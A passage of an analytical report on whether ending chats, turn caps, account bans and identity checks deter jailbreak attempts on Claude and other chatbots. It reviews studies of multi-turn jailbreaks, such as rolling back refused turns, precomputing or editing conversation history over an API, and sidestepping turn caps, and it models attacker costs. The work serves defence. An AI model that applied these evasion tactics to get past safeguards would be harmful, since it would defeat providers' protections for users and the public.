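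Linking activity to a particular user is harder when people reach a model through another company's product. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the customer's whole account, which may represent thousands of people. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* advises developers to consider assigning an ID to each user, but passing the IDs to Anthropic is optional. Without them, Anthropic can see violations in a developer's traffic but may not be able to tell which user is responsible.

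The most drastic measure is a ban, and its use has increased sharply. Anthropic reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, January 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026). The table adds the figures for two earlier periods from Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
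|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

These figures cover every kind of violation, including breaches of the terms of service and use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The company gives no breakdown, so the figures can't be used to count jailbreakers. One person may also hold many accounts, especially if a program creates them. The nearly eightfold rise could reflect more misuse, but it could equally reflect more users, more automated sign-ups or stricter enforcement of the regional rules.

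Users appealed about 3.5% of bans in each of the last two periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled from one period to the next. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more willing to reverse bans. The figures don't give an overall error rate, because most banned users never appealed and some of them may have been innocent.

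### An ended chat as evidence

Supporters of ending conversations reply to sceptics that a company could both close the chat and count the closure against the account. Because Claude is supposed to end chats only as a last resort, an ending should be better evidence of persistence than a single block by a classifier. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends using refusals in a similar way, and calls a series of near-duplicates of refused requests a strong sign that someone is working on a jailbreak. A user who reopened the same subject minutes after Claude ended a chat about it would fit that pattern well.

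No company has clearly said that it counts ended chats towards an account ban. Anthropic's announcement that Claude can end chats mentions no penalty for the account. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeal* lists repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms and creating an account from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban, but not ended chats. Since unauthorised jailbreaking violates the usage policy, Anthropic could well ban someone for the behaviour that led Claude to end several chats, whether or not it counts the endings themselves. Auren comes closest to combining the two measures, since its blocks apply to the whole account.

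A company that counted ended conversations as a sign of misuse would need to exclude those that Claude closed at the user's request and those closed by a fixed turn cap. Claude also gives a warning before it ends a conversation for misuse, so an attacker who knew that endings were counted could leave once warned. The company would then mostly identify people who were careless or didn't know about the count.

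### Identity checks and privacy

Account penalties are less effective the easier it is to get another account. Anthropic's usage policy forbids banned users from returning through a different account and forbids anyone from using several accounts to get around its safeguards, but a rule alone won't stop someone who is already breaking other rules. Identity checks could make getting another account harder.

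Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may have to show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and take a live selfie. The company asks for this when people try to use certain capabilities, or as part of its checks for abuse. OpenAI also sometimes asks for government-issued identification, according to its page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

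Checks like these could supply the costly identities that Sun and colleagues call for, but only for the accounts they cover. Gadget Review reports that the privacy policy behind Anthropic's scheme covers individual consumer accounts, not Team, Enterprise or API customers. Automated attacks often run through an API. Anthropic has also not said that it uses the documents to recognise a banned person who opens a new account. It says only that verification helps it prevent abuse and enforce its policies, and that it uses the data solely to confirm who someone is.

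Monitoring users over time intrudes on their privacy in a way that ending a chat does not, because a model can end a chat using only the conversation in progress. In 2019, Chen and colleagues warned that keeping users' queries for longer than strictly necessary creates privacy risks, and their system stored compressed representations instead of the pictures themselves. Conversations with a chatbot can reveal much more than pictures sent to a classifier, and an identity check can link those conversations to a legal name.

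To limit the exposure, Anthropic has an outside company, Persona, hold the identity documents and selfies, although Anthropic can consult them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic also says it won't train models on them. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported worries that Anthropic might use the data for other purposes, which it denies.

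Businesses have their own reasons to object, since their conversations may contain trade secrets or customers' records. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes a system Anthropic plans to offer that will let business customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, and choose fully automated review. Until they get the system, eligible customers can use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention, so Anthropic has no earlier conversations to compare with the current one.

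## Whether a refused attacker does better to continue or to start again

Closing a chat hurts an attacker if the next message in it is more likely to succeed than a message in a new chat. If it isn't, the attacker should start a new chat anyway, so closing the old one changes nothing. Sceptics of ending conversations assume that an attacker loses little by starting again.

### The expected cost of a success

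Let h(t) be the chance that turn t succeeds, given that every earlier turn in the conversation failed. Suppose the attacker stops at the first success or after T turns, either by choice or because the company closes the chat. The expected cost of a success then follows in four steps:

1. The attacker reaches turn t only if all the earlier turns failed. The chance of this is R(t) = (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(t − 1)), with R(1) = 1.
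2. One run takes N = R(1) + R(2) + … + R(T) turns on average.
3. A run succeeds with probability P = 1 − R(T + 1).
4. If every run has the same independent chance, the attacker needs 1/P runs on average. All but the last fail, which makes (1 − P)/P restarts.

If a turn costs c and a restart costs s, the expected cost of a success is:

(c × N + s × (1 − P)) / P

Here s is the effort of opening a new chat or, if the company has blocked the account, getting another account. It excludes resending the earlier messages, because N already counts them.

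The table applies the formula to three invented attacks.

| Chance of success on each turn | When the run stops | Turns per success | Restarts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every turn | Only on success | 10 | 0 |
| 10% on every turn | After 5 turns | 10 | 1.4 |
| Zero for five turns, then 30% | Only on success | 8.3 | 0 |
| Zero for five turns, then 30% | After 8 turns | 10.9 | 0.5 |
| Zero for five turns, then 30% | After 6 turns | 20 | 2.3 |
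| Zero for five turns, then 30% | After 5 turns | Never succeeds | – |
| 20%, then 5%, then 1% | Only on success | 77.8 | 0 |
| 20%, then 5%, then 1% | After 2 turns | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| 20%, then 5%, then 1% | After 1 turn | 5 | 4 |

If every turn has the same 10% chance of success, the attacker needs ten turns on average, regardless of how many turns each conversation allows. A limit of five turns per conversation adds about 1.4 restarts on average, which hardly matters if opening a new chat takes a few seconds.

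The exact cap matters for the attack that builds up slowly. With a cap of six, the attacker has to do more than twice the work, and a cap of five stops the attack completely. Supporters of ending conversations have this situation in mind.

If the chance of success falls from 20% on the first turn to 5% and then 1%, the attacker does better to leave after one failed turn unless restarting takes more effort than three turns. Staying indefinitely makes sense only if restarting takes more effort than about 22 turns. When restarting takes little effort, ending the conversation on the second turn or later doesn't set this attacker back, and it may even help one who would otherwise have continued.

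More generally, sending one more message before restarting is worthwhile if its chance of success is greater than c / (s + V), where V is the expected cost of a success from a fresh start. In the fading example, if a restart costs as much as one turn, V is nine turns and the threshold is 10%, so a message with a 5% chance of success isn't worth sending. If the odds improve later, as in the slow-building attack, the attacker has to consider more than the next message.

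Real attackers learn from failed runs, which makes restarting more attractive than the formula suggests. The formula also doesn't account for requests that never succeed, however often the attacker restarts.

### Success by turn number

The Amazon paper *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring h(t). In it, a program held five-turn conversations with six models in seven languages. In English, excluding the two smallest models, 21% of conversations had produced an unsafe answer after one turn and 36% after five. Across the languages, the cumulative rate grew by 30–40% between the first and second turns but by only 5–7% between the fourth and fifth.

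For English, these figures imply an h(t) of 21% on the first turn, roughly 8–11% on the second and about 3% on the fifth. This looks much like the fading example and, taken at face value, suggests that attackers would do better to restart early.

However, the average success rate across many requests can fall from turn to turn even if the rate for each request stays the same. Suppose half of all requests have a 40% chance of succeeding on every turn and the other half never succeed. The average chance among conversations still going would be 20% on the first turn, 15% on the second and 11% on the third, because the easy requests succeed and drop out. Restarting wouldn't bring the chance back to 20%, because the same request would be just as hard in a new chat.

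One way to deal with this is to compare each request only with itself. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which tests AI agents, does so with a statistical model that gives each harmful goal its own baseline chance of a first jailbreak. But it counts successive attack strategies instead of turns, and it uses the method to study the effect of the attacker's language. The same method could show whether a fading curve reflects the conversation or only the mix of requests.

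Two other studies found that most successes came very early. In *PsychJail* (2026), an automated attacker that uses psychological persuasion succeeded after a median of one turn and an average of 1.20 to 1.37 turns, depending on which of four models it was attacking. Its training rewarded early success, which partly explains the pattern. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports four jailbreaks in 15 conversations, three in the first round and one in the second. That is far too few to establish a pattern, and the study presents the timing only as an observation about its own data.

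*AutoAdv*, by contrast, offers evidence for continuing. Its attacker stayed in the same conversation after each failure and rewrote its message in response to the refusal. Its results over five turns work out to a success rate of about 32% per turn, barely less than on the first turn alone. If some requests were harder than others, the rate should have fallen, because the easier ones would tend to succeed first. Either the requests were about equally hard or the attacker's chance on a given request improved as it went on. An attacker who rewrote its message in the same way but sent it in a new chat each time might have done as well, but *AutoAdv* didn't test this.

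### What a refusal does to the next turn

Singhania and colleagues report that in 29% of conversations, the models refused in their first reply. Of those conversations, 6.64% produced an unsafe answer by the fifth turn, compared with 54.7% of all conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 8.2% after a first-reply refusal and 40.6% overall.

A 6.64% chance spread over the four remaining turns is about 1.7% per turn. If restarting takes little effort, an attacker in this position does better to start again as soon as they have a new opening with better odds than that.

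Singhania and colleagues think the refusal itself lowers the attacker's chances, because it stays in the history until the conversation ends. That is plausible, since models tend to continue patterns in the text they read, but the figures show only that a refused attacker is in a poor position, not that the refusal is the cause. The requests that the models refused early may have been the hardest ones. The models refused 49% of the blunt questions from a public benchmark and only 12% of the openings that human testers had written. The comparison also favours the conversations without an early refusal, because some of them had already succeeded on the first turn.

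A better test would keep the requests the same and change only what stays in the history. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes close. Its automated attacker has a judge score every reply for risk. If a turn fails to raise the score, the attacker deletes that turn from the conversation the target reads, but keeps a note of what it tried and why it failed. The researchers also tested versions with parts of this design removed, under the same limit on messages per run.

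| Failed turns in the target's history | Attacker's own record of them | Success within five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Left in | Kept as a summary | 35.6% |
| Deleted | None | 36.1% |
| Deleted | Kept as the judge's explanations | 48.3% |
| Deleted | Kept as a summary | 51.1% |

Novikova and colleagues emphasise the attacker's memory, because deleting failed turns without remembering them achieved almost nothing. The first and last rows are more informative about refusals. The attacker kept the same kind of notes in both, but its success rate was 15.5 points higher when the target couldn't see the failures. So failed turns in the history seem to hurt an attacker, but deleting them helps only if the attacker remembers what went wrong.

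This is the best evidence on the question, but it is limited. The researchers ran the comparison on GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, both long out of date. The averages give a set of 15 tasks the same weight as a larger set, so one task in the smaller set can change a result by more than three points. The attacker also deleted every turn that failed to raise the risk score, whether or not the target had refused, so some of the benefit may have come from removing irrelevant or repetitive exchanges.

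In the same study, later success on HarmBench was two to five times as likely after a reply rose out of the lowest fifth of the risk scale. Further increases added little. Whether the model has begun to engage at all is therefore a rough guide to whether an attacker should continue, and a series of flat refusals is a good reason to leave. Differences in difficulty could again explain part of the pattern.

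Restarting wasn't especially productive in this study either. Against GPT-4o on HarmBench, Novikova and colleagues' attacker succeeded on 24.4% of the goals in one run and on 42.2% within five. The four extra runs therefore succeeded on less than a quarter of the remaining goals, or about 6.5% of those still left at each run. The attacker didn't carry its notes from one run to the next, and one that did might get more out of each restart.

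### What a restart would lose

An attacker who leaves a chat also loses whatever in it was helping, and that loss can be large. *Automating Deception* (2025) tested the same attacks with and without the earlier conversation meant to set them up. For requests about illegal activities, the attacks succeeded against GPT-4o mini 0.70% of the time without that history and 33.50% of the time with it.

If all the requests were equally hard, an attacker would need on average about 143 tries when sending only the final message, or about three runs when building up the history each time. Rebuilding the history would therefore take fewer messages if each run was shorter than about 48 turns.

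Russinovich and colleagues found a similar effect in a small experiment with Llama 2 70B. They made three requests, the last for a paragraph containing a swear word, and estimated compliance from the probability that the model's reply would begin with "Sure". For the last request, this probability was 99.9% after both earlier turns but 17.3% without the first. It fell below 1% when the last request named the word instead of referring back to it. This is one mild example on an old model, but it shows that an attack can depend on a particular earlier turn.

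In other cases the history was useless or even harmful to the attacker, who would lose nothing by abandoning the conversation. *Automating Deception* reports that, even with the history, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with only 0.20% of the illegal requests and none of the offensive ones. With GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, requests for offensive content were less likely to succeed with the history than when made directly.

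The slow-building example is therefore realistic for some combinations of model and subject, although none of these studies found an attack that had no chance of success before the sixth turn. The fading example seems to fit better when the model has already refused a blunt request, but it is uncertain how much the attacker's odds would recover in a new chat.

### Why attackers delete refused turns

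So far the attacker has had two choices, to continue with the refusal in the history or to give up the whole conversation. A rollback adds a third, to remove only the failed turn.

Crescendo, the best-known multi-turn attack, has used this technique from the start. When Russinovich and colleagues tested Crescendo by hand in 2024, they usually edited and resubmitted refused questions, or started a new chat if the app didn't allow editing. They allowed themselves at most four attempts per task. Their automated version deletes a refused question from the chatbot's history but keeps it in the attacker's own records, marked as refused or filtered. It can do this up to ten times per run.

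Commercial testing tools work in much the same way. Promptfoo's *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Strategy*, part of the documentation for its AI application testing tool, describes returning to an earlier point in the conversation after a refusal. It says this saves an enormous amount of time compared with manual testing, because testers don't have to rebuild the conversation. One of the tool's attackers also records every refusal and shares successful tactics across the whole test.

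Published attacks probably use rollbacks for both of the reasons suggested by Novikova and colleagues' experiment. A rollback removes the refusal from the conversation the target sees, and it lets the attacker try something else without repeating the preparation. The technique's popularity is some evidence that refusals in the history hinder attackers, but the time saved would be enough to explain why attackers use it.

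Rollbacks can also weaken a turn cap. Suppose the cap is six turns, and the attack is the one that has no chance for five turns and a 30% chance on each later one. If the attacker has to restart after every failure, a success takes 20 messages on average. With rollbacks, the attacker can prepare once and then keep replacing the sixth message, which lowers the average to 8.3. This works if the cap counts only the turns that remain in the history. If it counts every message the user has sent in that chat, including deleted ones, the average is 20 again. No study has tested this difference, but it follows from how the company counts turns.

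Over an API, an attacker may be able to skip the preparation as well. Microsoft's *Precomputing Turns for Attacks*, a guide for its own testing software, says that if a system lets testers modify the conversation history, they can generate the early turns in advance and start an attack partway through. It recommends this particularly for testing a new model after an old one. An attacker who can do the same can begin with what would have been the sixth turn, so a cap on new messages loses most of its effect.

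Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) suggests that providers make conversation histories harder to alter by keeping a limited history on their own servers, or by signing each history with a secret key so that they can detect changes. A signature would stop an attacker from inventing replies, but it wouldn't by itself stop a rollback, because the attacker could send back an earlier version of the history with its valid signature. To prevent that, the provider would have to keep a record that the conversation had continued.

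Novikova and colleagues propose a defence that is closer to what is needed, though they haven't tested it. The provider would keep a record of refused or abandoned exchanges and give a short summary of them to the model or a separate monitor, so the attacker could no longer hide earlier failures by deleting them. In principle, the record could also survive a restart if the provider attached it to the account.

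### Attacks that never trigger an ending

A more basic weakness of a rule that ends conversations after refusals is that successful attacks may not provoke any. In Singhania and colleagues' data, only about 3.5% of successes came in conversations that began with a refusal, so closing those conversations after the first reply would have left the rest untouched. A rule that also counted later refusals might have caught more, but the study doesn't report how many successful conversations contained one.

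Ending conversations because of refusals mostly closes those in which the attacker was already doing badly, since the success rate after a refusal is low. If the refusals themselves make later attempts less likely to succeed, ending the chat frees the attacker from that effect. If the request was too hard, the attacker probably wouldn't have got the answer in that chat anyway.

Attackers can also learn to avoid refusals. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trains a small model to carry out multi-turn attacks and penalises it for each turn that the target refuses. The penalty is meant to teach the model which turns are unhelpful, but it should also make the model less likely to trigger a rule that ends the conversation. The study doesn't test this.

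Rollbacks hide refusals from any rule based only on the current history. Claude decides to end a chat from what it reads, so an attacker who deletes each refusal could be refused many times without Claude ever seeing two refusals together, though the company could still count them. In Novikova and colleagues' experiments, the attacker discarded about half of its turns, and between 68% and 94% of its multi-turn runs used up all their retries. Not all of the discarded turns were refusals, but server records that included them would have contained far more evidence of an attack than the target model saw.

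A turn cap doesn't depend on refusals, but it wouldn't have stopped most of the attacks in *PsychJail*, which succeeded on the first turn.

### The missing experiment

The closest published test of what an ending might do is the limited setting in *MT-JailBench*, where some attacks kept nearly all their success and others lost much of it. This setting doesn't test endings directly, because Zhang and colleagues banned restarts, restricted retries and cut the total number of interactions together. An ending forces the attacker to restart but lets them do so as often as they like. Crescendo's steady results show that it can work without restarts, but not how well it would work if the attacker were forced to restart. The attacks that did worse lost several advantages at once, so the results can't show which loss mattered.

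In the framework, defences are also filters that block or rewrite text on its way in or out, and they cannot close the conversation. Its attackers have elaborate rules for when to continue. Chain of Attack checks whether the history is helping by comparing the target's latest answer with one given without any history. If the latest answer is further from the goal than both the answer without history and the previous turn's answer, the attacker backtracks.

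None of the multi-turn attack tests discussed so far closed the chat and then let the attacker return. Ensign et al. and Mehta gave models a way to leave and studied when the models used it, but no attacker came back with a revised approach. The claim that ending the conversation sets some attackers back a lot and others not at all is therefore an inference from the cost formula and from experiments designed for other purposes.

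Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by giving the same attacker the same goals and total number of messages, with and without ending the chat after a set number of refusals. The attacker would keep its notes between chats. Comparing the number of goals achieved would show whether the endings reduced the attacker's success, left it unchanged or increased it by forcing the attacker out of hopeless conversations. Running the test with and without rollbacks would show how much of the effect remains when an attacker can edit the history.

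## Whether people stop when they are refused, warned or cut off

An automated attacker keeps trying until its budget runs out, but a person may get bored, take the hint or worry about getting caught. Ending a chat could therefore deter people even if it would barely slow a program down. Researchers have good data on what people do after a refusal, which is a milder obstacle, but almost none on what they do after a chat is ended.

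### What people do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how a refusal affects whether the user sends another message in the same conversation. The data came from two public collections of real chats, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which together cover 15 models. People who make risky requests tend to send fewer messages even when the model answers them, so Kireyev compared conversations in which a model happened to refuse the opening message with others in which the same model answered a nearly identical one. This comes close to a randomized experiment. The analysis covered only opening messages that a moderation tool had rated at least slightly risky, and it adjusted for their wording and risk score.

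Thirteen samples, each covering one model and one set of conversations, had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, shown in the table, a refusal clearly made the user less likely to send another message. The two percentages in each row follow from Kireyev's estimates of the effect and of how much labelling error would cancel it out.

| Sample | Would send another message after an answer | Sent another message after a refusal | Effect of refusal (percentage points) |
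|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 34% | 17% | −17.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 28% | 14% | −13.4 |
| Vicuna 33B | 30% | 18% | −11.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 31% | 21% | −9.8 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | 18% | 10% | −7.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 30% | 22% | −7.1 |
| GPT-4o, extra risky requests | 10% | 7% | −2.9 |

A refusal cut the chance of another message by a quarter to a half in these samples. The other six samples showed no clear effect. Most people would have left after one message even if the model had answered, so a refusal could have discouraged only a minority.

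People who stayed after a refusal mostly kept asking. Kireyev had a model classify 3,046 messages that followed a refusal. Of the non-empty messages, 58% repeated or reworded the request, another 20% escalated, for example with a jailbreak prompt or a threat, and only 10% changed the subject. If those shares applied to GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, about 11% of refusals led to another try in the same conversation.

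Users in the GPT-3.5 Turbo sample were unusually persistent, and 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model generate a new reply, and in a spot check the new reply frequently contained what the model had just refused to give. This was the only one of the 13 samples in which refusals seemed to make people send noticeably more messages. The estimated increase was 8.2 points, with large uncertainty (95% confidence interval −5.9 to 22.2). It fell to 1.9 points when Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, which suggests that a set of persistent people produced most of the increase.

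However, someone who leaves a conversation hasn't necessarily given up. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo sample, one user submitted the same well-known jailbreak prompt in two chats in the same month, left the chat where the model refused and continued the one where it complied. This was common. Kireyev matched 739 refused conversations in that sample with answered ones that had similar openings, and in 455 of the pairs the openings were almost word for word the same. In the three largest WildChat samples, including this one, both conversations came from the same internet address in 77–84% of such pairs.

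For at least a fifth of the 2,613 refusals in the GPT-3.5 Turbo sample, the same address also got an answer to a similar opening in another chat, assuming each pair contains a different refused conversation. Some of those answers may have come before the refusal, and several people can share an address. Even so, part of the drop in the table must come from people moving to a new chat rather than stopping. Both collections come from free research sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, so the rates may differ on an ordinary consumer app.

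### What people say they do

People's own accounts suggest more persistence than the logs do. In mid-2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). Of the 351 people a chatbot had refused at least once, 231 (about two-thirds) said they had tried to get it to produce something it had deliberately refused, including 117 who said they had tried several times.

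The two sets of figures can both be right. The survey asked whether people had ever pushed back, while Kireyev measured what happened after a single refusal. Someone who accepts nine refusals and argues with the tenth would count as a jailbreaker in the survey but look mostly compliant in the logs. The survey also defined jailbreaking broadly enough to include people with harmless aims. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene, and another thought the chatbot had misunderstood the request.

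Entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and wanting specific information were about equally common motives, with 120 to 129 people naming each. A refusal gets in the way of someone who wants information, but it may make the exchange interesting for someone testing limits.

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, found the same attitude among enthusiasts. In the weeks after ChatGPT's release, they interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, most of them in their own time. The main motives were curiosity, fun and concern about what the technology might do. Some treated it as a game with set challenges, such as getting a model to explain how to cook methamphetamine. Most of the non-professionals estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. One described a trance of trial and error and said, "I'll get trapped for an hour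 or two".

For people like this, opening a new chat takes a few seconds and is a tiny part of the effort. Losing the text of a conversation might matter more, because most of the interviewees had no organised way of storing their prompts. But Claude's users don't lose the text when a chat is ended, since they can still edit it.

Inie and colleagues found their interviewees through public discussions of jailbreaking, and all of them denied any wish to do harm. The study is therefore good evidence about hobbyists but provides little evidence about criminals, who have reasons not to post their methods or talk to researchers.

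Many other users copy the hobbyists' prompts, so they lose little when a chat closes. *WildChat* (2024), which introduced one of the two collections Kireyev used, reports that many jailbreak prompts in that collection are exact copies of ones circulating online. Fifty-six people used one such prompt 408 times, or about seven times each, and it worked 61% of the time.

Some people open hundreds of new chats even when nothing has blocked them. Ensign and colleagues found 728 WildChat conversations about fish dying from farts, which they think probably came from one user.

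### The comparison nobody has published

No company or researcher appears to have compared people whose chats a model ended with similar people whose chats continued. Ensign and colleagues knew of no academic work that had examined models ending chats in detail when they wrote their 2025 paper, and they tested models rather than users. Anthropic calls Claude's ability to end chats "an ongoing experiment", but it has not published results about users' later behaviour.

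Kireyev's method could be adapted to test whether ending a chat deters users, because Claude's decision to end one presumably also varies between very similar conversations. An analyst could match chats that Claude ended with chats that had reached the same point but that it didn't end, then check whether the users returned to the subject over the next day or week. Users can't send another message in an ended chat, so the analyst would have to check their whole accounts. Otherwise, everyone who was cut off would look deterred.

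Such a study would need a lot of data. Anthropic has let outside groups use a system designed to protect privacy to analyse roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. If Claude ended one conversation in 10,000, a sample of that size would contain about 25 endings, too few to measure anything but a very large effect. Anthropic could draw a bigger sample from its own records and link each user's chats.

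The closest evidence comes from research on other kinds of unwanted behaviour. It can suggest how ending a chat might affect people, but only by analogy.

### Warnings on pornography sites

The best experiments studied men looking for illegal or borderline legal pornography. Jeremy Prichard, a criminal law professor at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues built fake websites and randomly selected some visitors to see a warning before entering.

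In the first trial, *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues assigned 419 visitors to five groups. The site claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography, which the researchers used as a stand-in for sexual images of children. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, then tested a site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. That trial included 528 men. Among those who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who read that sharing sexual images of people who appear to be under 18 is illegal, and 38% of those who saw the same text with an animation.

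The effect was larger in a third trial, with 474 men aged 18 to 30. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) used the "barely legal" site again and compared warnings meant to deter with messages that encouraged men to seek help. Three-quarters of the men who saw no message tried to enter, compared with 35–47% of those who saw one. Both kinds of message worked, and adding an image made no difference. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that grades crime-prevention programmes, rates such warnings as effective.

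In the second and third trials, warnings stopped about a quarter to a half of the men who would otherwise have gone ahead. Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, the warnings almost certainly caused the difference. But the trials measured only whether a man tried to enter that one site, so a man who turned back and found another would count as deterred.

A larger project put similar warnings on a real website. From February 2021, people in the UK who searched Pornhub for terms associated with child sexual abuse saw a message saying that such material is illegal and pointing them to a confidential support service. From March 2022, a simple chatbot with prewritten answers appeared alongside the warning. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) covers the results up to August 2023.

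The number of these searches fell over the period, and most sessions that triggered the warning once didn't appear to trigger it again. People who saw the warning more than once tended to search for something else afterwards. Very few people sought help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the support service's website and about 68 calls or chats with its helpline.

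Scanlan and colleagues describe the fall in searches as a clear deterrent effect, but their data can't show how much of it the warnings caused. They had no comparison group and no figures from before the first warning appeared. They counted browser sessions rather than people, so someone who came back on another device would look like a new visitor. The warning also depended on a list of banned search terms, so someone who switched to a word outside the list could keep searching without triggering it. The list now has more than 28,000 entries in several languages, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, the charity that ran the chatbot.

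The evaluation also couldn't detect whether people moved to other sites, because its browsing data came only from Pornhub in the UK. A fall in searches there could mean that people had stopped or that they had gone elsewhere.

How a warning is worded may affect whether people accept it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways chatbots refuse, suggests, without testing it, that users who feel condemned may contest the refusal. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes 553 chatbot conversations with people about toxic comments they had posted online. Many participants thanked the chatbot for its suggestions about how to behave, while others found it condescending.

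### Whether blocked crime moves elsewhere

People object to almost every lock, camera and police patrol on the grounds that protecting one street achieves nothing overall if burglars move to the next. Criminologists have therefore studied this effect, called displacement, for decades.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder or riskier to commit instead of changing the people who commit them. Across 102 evaluations, researchers had made 574 checks for whether crime had moved (displacement) or had also fallen beyond the places or targets the measure protected (diffusion of benefits). They found displacement in 26% of the checks and diffusion of benefits in 27%. When crime did move, less moved on average than was prevented.

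The 26% is the share of checks that found signs of displacement, not the share of crimes or criminals that moved, so it doesn't mean that 74% of would-be offenders gave up. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each check was "consistent with" displacement. The Center advises treating the results as a general guide to how likely displacement is.

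A later review of policing concentrated on small areas, *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), similarly found that displacement was "far from inevitable" and that nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. Together these reviews are good evidence against the claim that blocking an activity always just moves it. They do not show whether people go elsewhere when that is as easy as it is with a chatbot.

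### How far the analogies hold

The low rate of displacement in the crime reviews is a poor guide to what chatbot users will do, because they can just open a new chat. A burglar who gives up on one street has to find another, learn its layout and risk being seen there. Much of the crime that did not move elsewhere probably stopped because moving took effort.

Prichard's trials are a closer comparison, because the men needed only one click to continue and many still turned back. This is the strongest point in favour of ending chats as a deterrent, since it shows that even an obstacle that is easy to get past can deter people. A message can remind people that what they are doing is wrong, or that someone may have noticed.

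But those warnings concerned serious crimes that most people find shameful. Much of what chatbots refuse is legal, and a person who is curious or playing a game has little to feel ashamed of. The men also saw the warning before getting anything from the site, whereas Claude's warning comes after the user has decided more than once to carry on.

A closed chat might worry a user more than a warning on a website would, because the men in the trials could leave a strange website without giving a name, whereas someone who uses Claude in Anthropic's app has an account that the company can suspend. The effect would probably be stronger if Anthropic told users that closures counted against them.

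In all three comparisons, people who appear to stop may have switched to a substitute. The pornography studies couldn't measure whether people found another site, and crime researchers can check only the places and methods they think of. With chatbots, the nearest substitute is a new chat with the same company's chatbot, so the company can easily measure this most obvious form of displacement.

### Casual and determined users

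Casual users often leave after a single refusal, so few of them would reach the point where Claude ends a chat. Suppose 100 people make a forbidden request. Ninety are casual users with a 15% chance of continuing after each refusal, roughly the rate for GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, and ten are determined users with a 90% chance. After three refusals, an average of about seven determined users and 0.3 casual users would remain.

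On these assumptions, ending the chat at that point would stop almost no casual users beyond those the refusals had already stopped. An explicit warning at the first refusal would reach far more of them. Prichard's results suggest it might persuade some to stop, but nobody has tested whether it would stop more of them than an ordinary refusal.

People whose chats are closed have already kept going after being refused. Some will be like the hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed, who were happy to spend an afternoon on one attack and might treat a closed chat as part of the challenge. Others will be less patient, and a few of them may stop when the chat is closed. Based on the evidence, there is no good reason to expect closing the chat alone to stop more people than that.

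None of these studies followed criminals who needed a chatbot's help. Such criminals have the strongest reason to try again, but they may also have the most to fear from an investigation. A closed chat would probably deter them only if they took it as a sign that an investigation had begun.

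## Where blocked attackers can go instead

Closing a chat or banning an account achieves little against an attacker who can easily get the same help elsewhere. The options, in rough order of effort, are a new account with the same company, access bought from a reseller, another company's less protected model, and an open-weight model. Researchers have measured how good some of these substitutes are, but there is much less evidence that attackers turn to them because they were blocked.

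### New accounts and resold access

Some banned users come back. OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "recidivism" by an influence operation that probably originated in Russia. Other groups run several accounts at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a banned cluster of accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network that used ChatGPT to translate and write social media posts. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) covers another cluster, probably from China, whose users reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. OpenAI caught both clusters, so having many accounts protects an attacker only as long as the company can't link them.

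Nobody outside the companies knows how often banned users return with new accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) doesn't give the number of banned accounts that belonged to people the company had banned before.

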